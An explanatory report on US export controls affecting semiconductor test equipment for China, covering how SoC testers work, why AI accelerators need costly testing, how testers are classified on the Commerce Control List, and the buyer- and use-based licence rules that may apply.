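# US export controls on semiconductor test equipment for China and their effect on AI chip supply

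## What chip testers do and why AI chips need expensive ones

A semiconductor tester applies power and electrical signals to a chip and compares its responses with those of a working chip. The industry calls these machines automated test equipment, or ATE. Every processor goes through one at least twice before it ships. That includes AI accelerators, the chip packages that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the testers that can handle chips this complex.

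Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and much of the equipment used to make them. Public debate about these controls has mostly concerned the front end of production, where machines print and etch circuits on silicon wafers. Testing belongs to the back end, along with assembly and packaging. A Chinese company that gets AI chips made still has to test them, so a shortage of testers could in principle limit its output even if every earlier step went well. How likely that is depends on what testers do and how specialized the ones for AI chips are.

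### One accelerator, from wafer to shipment

Testing starts while the chip is still a die, one of many small rectangles on a wafer. In this first step, called wafer sort, a prober lifts the wafer until a die's contact pads touch the needles of a probe card, and the tester sends signals through the needles. The tester finds dies that have broken or shorted connections, leak too much current, or have logic or memory that gives wrong answers. Most of these are rejected. A die with only a few faulty cores may still be usable, because designers of large chips often include spares and the maker can switch off the faulty cores. Engineers at a Teradyne users' meeting presented a way to record this "partial good" status block by block.

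Packaging comes next, and it makes a missed fault more expensive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Blackwell GPU reportedly takes 3X to 4X longer to test than Hopper*, an Nvidia Blackwell GPU holds two compute dies and eight stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside them. The packaging plant bonds all ten pieces together, and removing one afterward is impractical. Suppose, for illustration, that each piece has a 1% chance of carrying a fault that earlier tests missed, and that the faults are independent. The chance that all ten are good is then 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, so about one package in ten fails. With a 5% chance per piece, about four in ten fail. Most of the failed packages contain nine good parts, which are thrown away with the bad one.

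Chipmakers pay for thorough wafer sort to avoid wasting HBM and packaging work on defective chips. Teradyne (2026) sells one of its newest instruments partly on the promise that customers can reduce this waste by moving tests to an earlier insertion (one pass of a chip through a test machine).

The finished package then goes to final test. A handler, a robot that moves and sorts chips, presses the package into a socket on a load board, the circuit board that connects the chip to the tester. The tester can then check for faults that wafer sort could not show, such as bonds that broke during assembly, bad links between the processor and its HBM, and circuits that work when cool and slow but fail at full speed and power. Chipmakers also use the results to grade the good chips by speed.

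Burn-in and system-level test often follow (Sean, *What Does Advantest Do?*, 2026). Burn-in means running the chip hot and at raised voltage, so that a weak part fails in the factory rather than six months later in a data centre. System-level test runs real software on the chip in conditions close to those of a real server, which exposes faults that appear only when many blocks work at once. Chipmakers use different machines for this. Teradyne says in its *Annual Report to Shareholders 2025* (2026) that customers want factory density, throughput and thermal performance from them.

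Chipmakers decide how much to test their chips at each stage. A chipmaker short of tester time can test less and accept more scrapped packages and more failures in the field. A shortage of testers would therefore probably lead first to more waste and less reliable chips, and would keep chips from shipping only if it became severe enough.

### Inside an SoC tester

Testers for complex logic are called SoC testers, after "system-on-chip", a chip that combines many functions. Nelson (2016), in a seminar at Auburn University, described a basic cycle in which the tester puts a pattern of ones and zeros on the chip's input pins, gives a clock pulse, reads the output pins, and compares the reading with the expected one. Electrical tests check whether every pin makes contact, how much current leaks in at the inputs, how much current the whole chip draws, and whether the output signals arrive on time.

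For each signal connection to the chip, the tester has a small circuit called the pin electronics, with a driver that sets a voltage and a comparator that reads one. Advantest puts a separate test processor behind every pin, a design it has kept for four generations, according to the company's *The Single Scalable Test Platform*. The circuits sit on cards that slide into the test head, so a buyer can order more digital cards or more power cards and change the mix later.

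The data rate, in gigabits per second (Gbps), is the speed at which one channel sends or receives data. *直击2026湾芯展* (陆, 2026), a report from a chip fair in Shenzhen, gives the rule of thumb that a tester must be at least as fast as the interface of the chip it is testing. A slower tester may still find dead transistors, but it cannot show directly that the interface works at its rated speed.

Pattern memory, or vector memory, holds the test data, and its size matters mainly because of scan testing. A modern chip keeps its working state in millions of one-bit cells called flip-flops, which outside pins cannot reach individually, so designers add wiring that links them into long chains. The tester shifts a pattern into the chains, lets the chip run for a clock cycle or two, then shifts the result out and compares it with the expected one. As an illustration, testing a chip with 50 million flip-flops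 using 10,000 patterns means shifting in 500 billion bits, which takes five seconds over 100 channels at 1 Gbps each and fifty seconds over ten. Real designs compress the data heavily, which shortens these times, but more logic still means more data. A tester with too few channels, or too little memory to hold the patterns, takes longer to test each chip.

The device power supplies feed the chip during the test and must hold its voltage steady as its load jumps from almost nothing to the maximum. All of that power turns into heat. Advantest cools the tester's own electronics with water, and in final test the handler has to keep the chip at a set temperature.

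A tester can also check several chips at once, which is called multi-site testing. Teradyne's annual report describes this as the way leading manufacturers have cut the cost of a test. If a machine has 2,000 channels and a chip needs 500, four chips can share the machine. A large accelerator may need so many channels or so much current that the tester has little capacity to test another chip at the same time.

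The tester is general-purpose. Engineers adapt it to each chip design with a probe card for wafer sort, a load board for final test, and a test program that contains the patterns, the limits and the order of the steps. They write the program in the tester maker's own software, SmarTest for Advantest and IG-XL for Teradyne. Teradyne's *UltraFLEXplus* reports over 10,000 active IG-XL programmers. A chipmaker that changes brands has to convert the program and usually needs new boards as well, so it has reasons to keep its current brand even when a rival machine's specifications look as good.

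### Where AI chips strain the machine

The clearest reason AI chips need expensive testers is the current they draw. High-end AI chips can need 1,000 amps or more at a core voltage below 1 volt, according to everything PE's *Advantest Unveils Ultra High Current Power Supply*. A household socket circuit carries about 16 amps. At 1,000 amps, a resistance of one ten-thousandth of an ohm in the probe needles and board lowers the voltage by a tenth of a volt, which is more than a tenth of the whole supply. The tester has to measure the voltage close to the die and compensate for the loss each time the load changes. Advantest gives an accuracy of ±150 microvolts for its XPS256 power card. If a die shorts, runaway heating can destroy a probe card or socket, so Teradyne advertises a fast fault response in its newest power supply.

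Scan data has placed equal demands on the digital side of testers. When Advantest (2020) launched the current generation of its main SoC tester, it said the new digital card was a response to an "explosion of scan data volumes". Verigy's *Pin Scale 400 datasheet* describes an older card for the same family that holds 224 million vectors. Memory has grown a great deal since then, and Teradyne's UltraPin2200 card offers up to 16 gigabits for scan. Teradyne claims that the UltraPin5000-EM, a card it launched in September 2026, has up to 80 times more vector memory than other products on the market, but it did not name those products or give a size in bits.

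More memory helps, but both makers now also exploit the fact that AI chips contain many copies of the same core. In a single run of the test pattern, the digital card that Advantest (2026) introduced in April streams data to several cores at once and shows which of them failed. Teradyne's new card also compiles results for each core as the test runs.

Pin counts have risen too. Accelerator makers seldom publish how many connections a tester must drive, but channel counts on testers give an indirect measure. A digital card for Advantest's V93000 had 16 channels in 1999 and has 256 today, according to Advantest's *V93000*.

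Newer AI chips take longer to test. Advantest's chief executive, Doug Lefever, told the Financial Times that a Blackwell GPU takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper, the previous Nvidia generation, according to Tom's Hardware. Sean cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that final test of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, takes about seven times as long as Hopper's. Both figures are second-hand ratios with no absolute test times given, and Lefever has a commercial interest because Advantest sells testers. Part of the Blackwell increase comes from having two compute dies per package where Hopper has one, so Lefever's figure works out to one and a half to two times as long per die.

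Advantest told investors in its *Q1 FY2026 (Three months ended June 30th, 2026) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026) that accelerators and server CPUs need roughly similar testing at wafer sort, with CPUs perhaps needing slightly more, but that accelerators need longer and more intensive testing at final test. It added that customers often don't know how long a new chip will take to test, or how many insertions it will need, until they have finished the design and measured the first samples.

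Neither company publishes a price list, but two of Sean's numbers give a rough average price. Advantest expects SoC tester sales of ¥1,375 billion in the year to March 2027 and can build a little over 5,000 such testers a year, which works out to about ¥275 million, or $1.8 million, each. That estimate could be too high because the sales figure probably includes extra cards for machines customers already own, or too low because Advantest may ship fewer testers than it can build. A machine with a full load of cards for accelerators presumably costs more than the average. Advantest also says that today's testers carry about twice the resources of those it built in 2020, including a lot of DRAM, which AI servers have made scarce.

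### The V93000 EXA Scale and the UltraFLEXplus

The V93000 began in 1999 as a Hewlett-Packard product and passed through Agilent and Verigy before Advantest bought Verigy in 2011. EXA Scale is its current generation. Teradyne's counterpart is the UltraFLEXplus, the newest member of its UltraFLEX family. The makers' own specifications give this picture:

| | V93000 EXA Scale | UltraFLEXplus |
|---|---|---|
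| Sizes | Several test heads, from the CX class to the LX class | 6, 12 or 24 card slots |
| Channels per digital card | 256 (Pin Scale 5000) | 512 (UltraPin2200) |
| Top data rate of a general digital card | 5 Gbps | 5 Gbps (UltraPin5000-EM) |
| High-current power card | 640 A (XHC32) | 1,280 A (UltraVS64-HP) |
| High-speed serial card | 32 Gbps with two-level signals | 112 Gbps with two-level signals (UltraPHY 224G) |
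| Software | SmarTest 8 | IG-XL |

The table doesn't show which machine is better overall. A card with twice the channels is no advantage if the test head holds half as many cards, and both companies let customers combine power supplies. Teradyne quotes 5,120 amps for one combined supply and more than 15,000 for a whole test cell. Advantest doesn't limit how many XHC32 cards can be combined. The largest UltraFLEXplus would have 12,288 digital channels with UltraPin2200 cards in every slot, but a real machine needs many of those slots for power supplies. The table does show how quickly the current per card is increasing. Teradyne's earlier core supply, the UltraVS64, delivers 320 amps per card, a quarter of what the new one does.

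Little in these catalogues is specific to AI, which matters for export control. Teradyne's page for the UltraFLEXplus lists applications including mobile processors, network processors, storage controllers and audio chips. Advantest told investors in July 2026 that its configurations for different computing chips are often very similar and that customers can buy capacity and rearrange it as needed. Load boards and cards from the previous V93000 generation also work in the EXA Scale machines. A test house can use the same machine for server CPUs one quarter and accelerators the next, and it can upgrade an old machine by buying cards. A government that wants to restrict the testing of AI chips without affecting other tester sales would have to set a technical cutoff within a continuous range of configurations, or else restrict sales by buyer and intended use.

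### The market and its buyers

Both companies put the 2025 market for semiconductor testers at about $9.0 billion. Advantest's *FY2025 (Period Ended March 31st, 2026)* (2026) divides this into $6.9 billion for SoC testers, about 68% more than the year before, and $2.1 billion for memory testers. In July, Advantest's *Q1 FY2026 (Three months ended June 30th, 2026)* (2026) forecast a 2026 market of $13.0 to 14.5 billion, including $10.5 to 11.5 billion for SoC testers. The trade association SEMI expects test equipment sales to rise 31% to $15.3 billion in 2026, as 陆 reports. That implies nearly $11.7 billion for 2025, so SEMI must be counting more kinds of equipment than the two makers do.

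Advantest estimates its share of the SoC tester market in 2025 at 66%, up about ten percentage points from 2024, and says it has most of the business in AI accelerators. In July it said its share in high-performance computing was higher than 66% and that it saw a way to exceed 70% of the overall SoC tester market.

Teradyne's annual report doesn't give a comparable market share. Nearly 80% of its $3.2 billion revenue, or about $2.5 billion, came from semiconductor test, which is 28% of a $9.0 billion market. That revenue includes hard-disk testers and other products outside the two main categories, so its share of SoC and memory testers was probably somewhat lower. In memory testers, the brokerage Soochow Securities, whose figures 陆 quotes, gives Advantest 61% and Teradyne 24% for 2025. The 61% is close to Advantest's own estimate of around 60%, which makes Soochow's other figures somewhat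 more credible. Smaller firms have the rest. Teradyne names SPEA and Cohu as competitors and mentions "emerging Asian companies", which presumably include the Chinese makers.

Four kinds of company buy these machines: chipmakers with their own factories, "fabless" designers such as Nvidia that have none, foundries that make wafers for others, and test houses (OSATs) that assemble and test chips for others. The company that chooses the tester is often not the one that pays for it. Teradyne distinguishes the specifying customer, usually the chip's designer, from the purchasing customer, who places the order and receives the machine. Advantest's sales to Taiwan rose in its 2025 financial year mainly because foundries and test houses bought testers to meet tighter quality requirements from several US fabless customers. The buyer named on an order may therefore be a test house with many clients,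 which makes it hard to tell whose chips the machine will test.

### How a US export control works

US export controls require a company to get a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular transaction, before supplying an item to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the main rules for commercial goods, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first checks whether the EAR apply to the item. They cover goods that leave the United States and some goods that foreign companies make abroad. If the EAR apply, the exporter checks the item, the buyer and the use, any one of which can make a licence necessary. The Commerce Control List gives each listed item a code and shows which destinations need a licence. The Entity List, the most important of several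 lists of buyers, names organisations that cannot receive specified goods without a licence. The EAR also restrict supplies for certain purposes, including some military work and some kinds of advanced chipmaking, even when the item is ordinary and the buyer is on no list. BIS may grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse, and it has announced that it will normally refuse for some buyers and uses. If none of the checks shows that a licence is required, the exporter can ship without asking BIS. Teradyne's annual report makes similar distinctions, listing separate business risks from US rules on particular customers, on military users in China, and on chipmaking equipment bound for certain end uses there.

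## Finding out whether a tester is on the US control list

The codes on the Commerce Control List are called Export Control Classification Numbers, or ECCNs. In 3B992, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. The last three digits identify the entry. Entries whose three digits start with 0 mostly come from lists that the United States and other governments have agreed on, and those starting with 9 are mostly American additions.

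An exporter can work out a tester's classification code itself or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling. To work it out, the exporter first establishes what the machine does, what its maker designed it for and how well it performs. It then looks for a control list entry that describes such a machine and compares the machine's specifications with the entry's limits. BIS has an online guide to the process but warns that using it doesn't guarantee the right classification.

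After finding the entry, the exporter still has to check whether it requires a licence for China. Each entry lists reasons for control, and the three that matter here are national security (NS), regional stability (RS) and anti-terrorism (AT). The exporter usually looks these up in the Commerce Country Chart, a table with a row for each country. China is marked in the NS columns but not in the AT columns, which apply to a few countries such as North Korea. Some newer entries name the destinations themselves, often as "Country Group D:5", the group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. A machine can therefore be on the list and still go to China without a licence, provided that no separate restriction applies to the buyer or the use.

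### The entry for test equipment

The relevant entries are in *The Commerce Control List* on eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations. In the version current to 12 August 2026, the entry that sounds most like an SoC tester is 3B002, whose heading describes "test or inspection equipment" specially designed for "finished or unfinished semiconductor devices". The entry covers only the equipment in the three paragraphs below the heading, because the heading continues "as follows".

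Paragraph a covers equipment that tests the S-parameters of certain microwave transistors, meaning how much of a high-frequency signal they reflect and how much they pass on. Paragraph b covers testers of certain microwave integrated circuits, mainly amplifiers of the kind found in radar and radio links. Paragraph c covers tools that inspect extreme ultraviolet (EUV) masks, the patterned plates from which the most advanced lithography machines print circuits.

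A tester for digital processors is none of these. But the seller must check the configuration as well as the model name, because a version built around radio-frequency cards for the listed amplifiers could come under paragraph b. The seller may also need to check unusual high-frequency cards against 3A002, which covers certain general-purpose electronic instruments.

The US controls equipment under paragraphs a and b for reasons that include national security, so it needs a licence for China. A fairly small bench for testing radar amplifiers can therefore face a stricter rule than an AI accelerator tester that costs a couple of million dollars.

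An older version of 3B002 did have a paragraph for digital testers, with a speed limit that US regulators at one point raised from 60 MHz to 333 MHz. A present-day SoC tester with 5 Gbps channels would have been about 15 times over the higher limit. *Annex a ECCN categories*, a later copy of the list from the distributor Westcon-Comstor, marks that paragraph "[Reserved]", which means that regulators had emptied it. The heading in that copy mentions only test equipment. Regulators have since added inspection equipment to the heading and a paragraph on EUV masks to the entry, so 3B002 has become looser for digital testers and stricter for inspection tools.

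### The lower-tier entry that fits an SoC tester

Equipment for testing or inspecting electronic components that isn't in 3B002, 3B993 or 3B994 may come under 3B992. Paragraph 3B992.b.4.b describes an SoC tester quite well. It covers program-controlled equipment, specially designed for testing integrated circuits, that can do functional testing at a "pattern rate" above 20 MHz. It also covers testers with a pattern rate between 10 and 20 MHz if they can handle packages with more than 68 terminals.

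A technical note defines the pattern rate as the tester's maximum frequency of digital operation, which it equates with the highest data rate the tester can reach without multiplexing (combining several slower channels into a faster one). The general digital cards of both leading makers reach 5 Gbps, 250 times the limit. Even if a maker combined eight channels to reach that rate, each channel would run at 625 MHz, still about 30 times the limit.

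The paragraph doesn't cover testers specially designed for memory chips. It also doesn't cover testers that users cannot program, if the chips they test are in neither entry 3A001 nor entry 3A991. An SoC tester doesn't qualify for this second exception, even when it tests AI accelerators, which have their own entry (3A090), because customers write their own test programs for it.

Items in 3B992 are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, so the list alone does not require a seller to get a licence to ship an SoC tester to China. The same is true of cards that customers add later, because the entry also covers specially designed parts, components and accessories.

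The neighbouring entry, 3B991, covers manufacturing equipment, including less advanced versions of many front-end machines and some assembly machines, such as those that bond dies into packages. A tester doesn't belong there, but an exporter who misclassified it there would reach the same licensing result for China, because 3B991 is also subject only to anti-terrorism controls.

### Why inspection tools are a different matter

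A tester runs the circuit, which inspection and metrology tools do not. An inspection tool scans the wafer with light or electrons during manufacturing to look for particles and misshapen patterns. A metrology tool measures things such as the thickness of a film or the alignment of two layers. News reports often treat testers and inspection tools as one kind of equipment. The control list adds to the confusion by putting them in the same group, as does the Chinese word 检测, which can mean either.

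The list has two tiers for inspection tools. The lower tier, in 3B992 alongside the testers, covers certain automatic optical tools that find defects of 0.6 micrometres (600 nanometres) or less. The upper tier is in 3B993, which BIS added in December 2024. It covers tools for wafers of 300 mm or more that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less and that have at least one of several other features, such as a light source below 400 nanometres or two or more electron beams. 3B993 also covers some metrology tools, including certain machines that measure the alignment of layers to within half a nanometre.

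BIS added 3B994 at the same time, for equipment that "enables" the production of advanced chips. This heading also ends in "as follows", so it covers only the items listed below it. Those are ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the wafer, and optical metrology tools with software for measuring the non-planar, or three-dimensional, transistors used in advanced chips. Testers are not listed, though "enables" alone could be read to include them, since processors are tested before they ship.

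Both entries carry regional stability and anti-terrorism controls. The details are in separate provisions, some of which cover particular buyers or chipmaking uses. A report that Washington has restricted "inspection and test equipment" may therefore be right about a defect scanner but wrong about an SoC tester.

Testers have no such upper tier. One likely reason is that a tester's data rate doesn't separate older from newer production, because a networking chip made on an older process can need as fast a tester as a new processor. For inspection tools, 21 nanometres works as a dividing line because the smallest defect a tool can find is closely related to the generation of chips it is useful for.

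### Is there a threshold for SoC testers?

No US rule sets a data rate, channel count or power level above which an SoC tester needs a licence for China. The control list of August 2026 has numerical limits for digital testers only in 3B992, where they trigger anti-terrorism controls. It sets no limits on digital testers' supply current or pattern memory, the features that AI chips strain most.

The Bureau of Industry and Security amended the list again in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its summary, the rule restricts exports to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, and makes it harder for some chip designers to get advanced logic chips from foundries and packaging companies. The summary doesn't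 mention test equipment. An exporter would still check the wording of 3B992 on the day of shipment, as with any entry.

Lawmakers from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to tighten equipment controls and bring US, Dutch and Japanese rules closer together. According to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026), the bill targets wafer fabrication equipment that China can't yet reliably make for itself, and it had not become law by 22 July. Testers are not usually classed as wafer fabrication equipment.

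### Software and technical knowledge

A tester's software has its own entries. The stricter one, 3D002, covers software for using equipment in 3B002 and some front-end machines. Advantest's SmarTest and Teradyne's IG-XL operate testers in 3B992, so they would come under 3D991 instead. The matching entry for technology, which in the EAR means technical information such as designs and operating know-how, is 3E991. Both 3D991 and 3E991 have only anti-terrorism controls, so the ordinary software and know-how for an SoC tester are treated the same as the machine. Newer inspection and metrology tools have separate entries, 3D993 and 3D994 for software and 3E993 and 3E994 for technology.

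The test program for a particular chip may be controlled separately from the tester. Entry 3D001 covers software specially designed for the "production" of several kinds of listed goods, including the AI chips and high-bandwidth memory in 3A090, and the EAR define production to include testing. A US engineering firm that wrote a test program for a Chinese accelerator above the 3A090 performance limits would therefore probably need a licence to send it to China, even though the tester that runs it would not. The technology entry 3E001 has a similar scope and could apply to detailed test specifications. A Chinese chip designer's own engineers can write the program in China, so this matters more for the tester makers' application engineers, who help customers develop programs.

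### Classifying three machines

Neither Advantest nor Teradyne appears to publish ECCNs for its testers. Advantest's *Export Control* describes a policy of following each country's laws, backed by in-house rules. The classifications below are therefore interpretations of the control list, and a maker that knows its machine in detail could classify it differently.

A V93000 EXA Scale or an UltraFLEXplus with digital and power cards for AI accelerators falls under entry 3B992.b.4.b, because it performs functional tests on integrated circuits at far more than 20 MHz. The front-end entries don't apply because it doesn't process wafers, and it isn't one of the microwave testers or mask inspection tools in 3B002. The much stricter entry 3B611 covers testers specially designed for military electronics, which this one wasn't.

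A tester built only for HBM is harder to classify. The exception for memory testers excludes it from 3B992.b.4.b. 3B992.b.4.a has no such exception, but it covers only testers for unpackaged dies that can test at more than 18 GHz. HBM runs at roughly 10 Gbps per pin, so its testers don't need to go that high. That leaves 3A992.a, which covers "electronic test equipment, n.e.s." (not elsewhere specified). The heading of 3A992 refers to general-purpose equipment, and a maker could argue that a dedicated memory tester isn't general-purpose. If that argument held, the machine would be EAR99, the label for goods that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own. The choice between 3A992.a and EAR99 makes no difference for exports to China, but it would for Pakistan, because 3A992 has a special licence requirement for that country.

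The answer may also change if the machine tests logic as well. The bottom die of an HBM stack is a logic chip, and a tester designed for both kinds of die might not count as specially designed for memory. It would then be classified under 3B992.b.4.b again, with no licence requirement for China.

The prober used in wafer sort has its own paragraph, 3B992.b.3, which covers program-controlled probers that can position more finely than 3.5 micrometres, test devices with more than 68 terminals, or test above 1 GHz. A prober for AI dies easily meets the second criterion, since these dies have thousands of contacts. Probers that work at 4.5 kelvin or below on wafers of 100 mm or more instead fall under 3B904, which has a worldwide licence requirement. They are useful for quantum devices, but ordinary AI chip production doesn't need them.

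| Machine | Deciding feature | Likely code | Licence for China from the list alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship SoC tester | Functional testing above 20 MHz | 3B992.b.4.b | No |
| Tester for HBM only | Special design for memory | 3A992.a or EAR99 | No |
| Prober for AI wafers | More than 68 terminals | 3B992.b.3 | No |
| Cryogenic prober | Operation at 4.5 kelvin or below | 3B904 | Yes |

The table assumes that the EAR apply to the machine at all, which is a separate question for testers made outside the United States.

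### Testers on show in Shanghai

The makers' marketing in China is consistent with this reading. Advantest (2026) announced on 18 March that it would show products for high-performance computing and advanced memory at SEMICON China, a trade fair in Shanghai from 25 to 27 March. These included products for the V93000 EXA Scale, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Advantest to showcase latest test solutions at SEMICON China 2026 in Shanghai* (2026). Teradyne (2026) advertised four test products at the same fair and sponsored a forum there on AI applications and automotive chips.

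Two large exporters promote these products openly in Shanghai, which suggests that US law doesn't bar all sales of them to China. This is weak evidence, though, and the text of the list is a much better guide. A trade fair notice doesn't give a machine's ECCN, and "solutions" can mean a card or a software demonstration instead of a complete tester. The notice also doesn't show who could buy one, since the seller might be free to supply a V93000 to one visitor but need a licence to supply the same model to another.

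## Checking the buyer and the use

An SoC tester that falls under 3B992 can still need a licence for China because of its buyer or its use. The rules for both are in part 744 of the EAR, and several depend on what the seller knows about the deal. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid these rules by not asking who will use the machine.

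### The rules on supercomputers and advanced chips

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the main use-based rules in October 2022. BIS extended them to Macau in January 2023. In October 2023, BIS (2023) reorganized them and added a definition of "advanced-node" chips. Logic chips count as advanced-node if they are made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. Huawei's recent Ascend processors fall well within that definition.

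The current text is in section 744.23 of the EAR, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Its supercomputer provision requires a licence only for chips, computers and related parts with particular codes, when the seller knows that someone will use them to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China. Since 3B992 isn't one of those codes, the provision doesn't cover a tester, even one that will test the supercomputer's processors.

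The provision on advanced chips is much broader. It covers any item subject to the EAR, even a valve or a cable, if the seller knows it will be used to develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips. If the seller knows that the facility makes chips but not whether they are advanced, the provision covers only equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category of the control list. That still includes everything in 3B992.

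### Does testing count as production?

A tester for the final test of 7-nanometre processors needs no licence under the advanced-chip provision. Paragraph (a)(5) of the section excludes "back-end steps such as assembly, test, or packaging" from production, provided that they don't alter the chip's technology level, and testing doesn't change a chip's transistors. Without this exclusion, a seller would need a licence to supply an SoC tester to an advanced Chinese fab, because the EAR's general definition of production includes testing.

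Wafer sort is a slightly harder case because it often happens at the fab. The exclusion refers to "test" without distinguishing between stages, so the natural reading is that it covers wafer sort. A seller could be less confident about a machine that takes electrical measurements on half-finished wafers, since the fab uses those results to adjust its front-end steps. BIS invites companies to request an advisory opinion if they aren't sure whether a stage is back-end.

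The exclusion removes back-end steps only from "production". The provision also covers "development", which the EAR define to include testing prototypes. A tester could therefore need a licence if an advanced fab wants it to debug the first samples of a new processor or to find out why a new process gives low yields, even though an identical tester used for production would not.

The section doesn't define "technology level." The phrase more naturally refers to the manufacturing process, which packaging doesn't change. But packaging can combine several modest dies into a powerful accelerator, and someone could argue that this alters the technology level.

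The exclusion for back-end steps appears to have survived the 2026 amendments. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on AI chips for China, changed only the licence review standards in section 744.23. A parallel exclusion in the rules for US staff was still in force in August. The November rule on data centres also amended part 744, but its summary doesn't mention back-end steps.

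If a sale needs a licence under this section, the outcome depends largely on who owns the buyer. BIS applies a presumption of denial to companies headquartered in China and a presumption of approval to companies from the United States and allied countries, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake in them. It reviews applications case by case when a foreign-made product that doesn't need a licence does the same job. Teradyne could argue for this review if an equivalent Advantest machine were free of US control.

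### Parts for Chinese tester makers

Another provision of section 744.23 concerns companies in China that build chipmaking equipment, and the back-end exclusion doesn't apply to it. A supplier needs a licence to send any item on the control list to China if it will be used to develop or produce equipment in certain entries, including 3B992, which covers ordinary SoC testers.

A Chinese test house may be able to buy a complete American tester without a licence, but a Chinese company that wants to build a competing machine needs a licence to get a listed American chip for it. This requirement covers even chips in low-tier entries that could otherwise go to China freely, but not parts classified as EAR99, which have no entry on the list.

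The provision also covers indirect supply, such as a listed component that is built into a subassembly in a third country and then sent to a Chinese tester maker. A temporary general licence applies to some less sensitive parts that Chinese companies make under the direction of firms from the United States or allied countries. Without this licence, the rule could disrupt foreign equipment makers that buy parts from Chinese contractors.

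### Military buyers and the Entity List

A rule on military end users in China covers a set list of items, including 3B992. A seller who knows that a tester is for a company supporting the Chinese military therefore needs a licence. This rule has no exclusion for back-end work.

The Entity List affects more of the AI chip industry. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on it. Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes typical terms from a November listing of companies in Southeast Asia. These terms require a licence for "all items subject to the EAR" and set a "presumption of denial". Under such an entry, a tester, a spare card, an unlisted cable and a software update all need a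 licence.

The requirement applies when the listed company is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. Numbered footnotes on some entries extend it to certain goods made abroad. Footnote 1 applies to Huawei and many of its affiliates. Footnote 4 applies to companies involved in supercomputers and advanced chips, and BIS applied it to 13 Chinese chip developers in October 2023. BIS introduced Footnote 5 in December 2024 for companies linked to advanced chipmaking in China. BIS (2024) published the foreign-product rule for this footnote alongside a large set of Entity List changes.

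The advanced-chip provision of section 744.23 doesn't apply to goods for companies with footnote 5 on the Entity List, presumably because the list's own licence requirement already covers them. A seller to such a company can't rely on the back-end exclusion, because the Entity List has no similar exclusion.

Several of China's main AI chip designers are on the Entity List. BIS added Huawei and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon in 2019, Cambricon in 2022, and Biren and Moore Threads in 2023. It added Sophgo and 15 other companies in January 2025, while tightening its rules for foundries. The most important foundry on the list is SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors and was added in December 2020.

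Companies that mainly package and test chips are much rarer on the list. One is SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC helped found and BIS listed on the same day as SMIC. The largest Chinese assembly and test groups, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, don't appear to be on it. BIS can add a company at any time, so a seller has to check again before each shipment.

### What a breach can cost

In November 2024 BIS fined GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, $500,000 for sending wafers worth $17.1 million in 74 unlicensed shipments to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese back-end company on the list. GlobalFoundries blamed a data-entry error made before SJ Semiconductor was listed. The shipments needed a licence because of who received them, whether or not the same wafers would have needed one for other companies in China.

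A foundry's customer often chooses the test house, and the foundry ships the wafers there. Tester makers and other sellers of probe cards or spare parts may get similar delivery instructions, so they have to check the delivery address as well as the paying customer. Penalties can be far larger than in the GlobalFoundries case, as in the 2026 penalty against Applied Materials over machines that reached SMIC through South Korea.

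### Subsidiaries and the 50% rule

The Entity List normally applies only to the legal entities it names. A separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed company isn't automatically on the list, but the ownership is a warning sign that the seller should investigate.

BIS tried to change this in September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule, better known as the 50% rule, would extend the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Their stakes would be added together, so if one listed company held 30% of a test house and another held 25%, the test house would be covered even though neither controlled it.

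The rule had been in force for about six weeks when a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after the United States and China agreed a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company can therefore buy a tester without a licence if no other rule applies and the parent isn't a party to the deal.

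The January date affects sellers taking orders now because the rule in force on the day of shipment applies. A March delivery under a contract signed in December might need a licence, unless BIS extends the suspension again or rewrites the rule. BIS says it will consider the public comments on the original version in future rulemaking.

### Letters to individual companies

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending a company a letter. Exporters call this an "is-informed" letter because the regulations refer to a person "informed by BIS" that a licence is required. Under section 744.23, BIS can send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to one of the restricted uses. An official can give the notice orally, as long as a signed letter follows within two working days.

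BIS can send letters quickly and doesn't have to publish them. Nvidia received one in August 2022 that restricted its A100 and H100 chips, weeks before BIS issued public rules on such chips. In April 2026, BIS sent letters to equipment suppliers about Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group. BIS can use a letter to cut off particular supplies to a factory without putting its owner on the Entity List.

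A letter binds only the company that receives it. If BIS tells a maker of etching machines to stop supplying a Hua Hong plant, Teradyne faces no new licence requirement, although news of the letter might give it reason to check the plant more carefully. There is no public evidence that Advantest or Teradyne received a letter about Hua Hong, but a company might not disclose a letter that had little effect on its sales.

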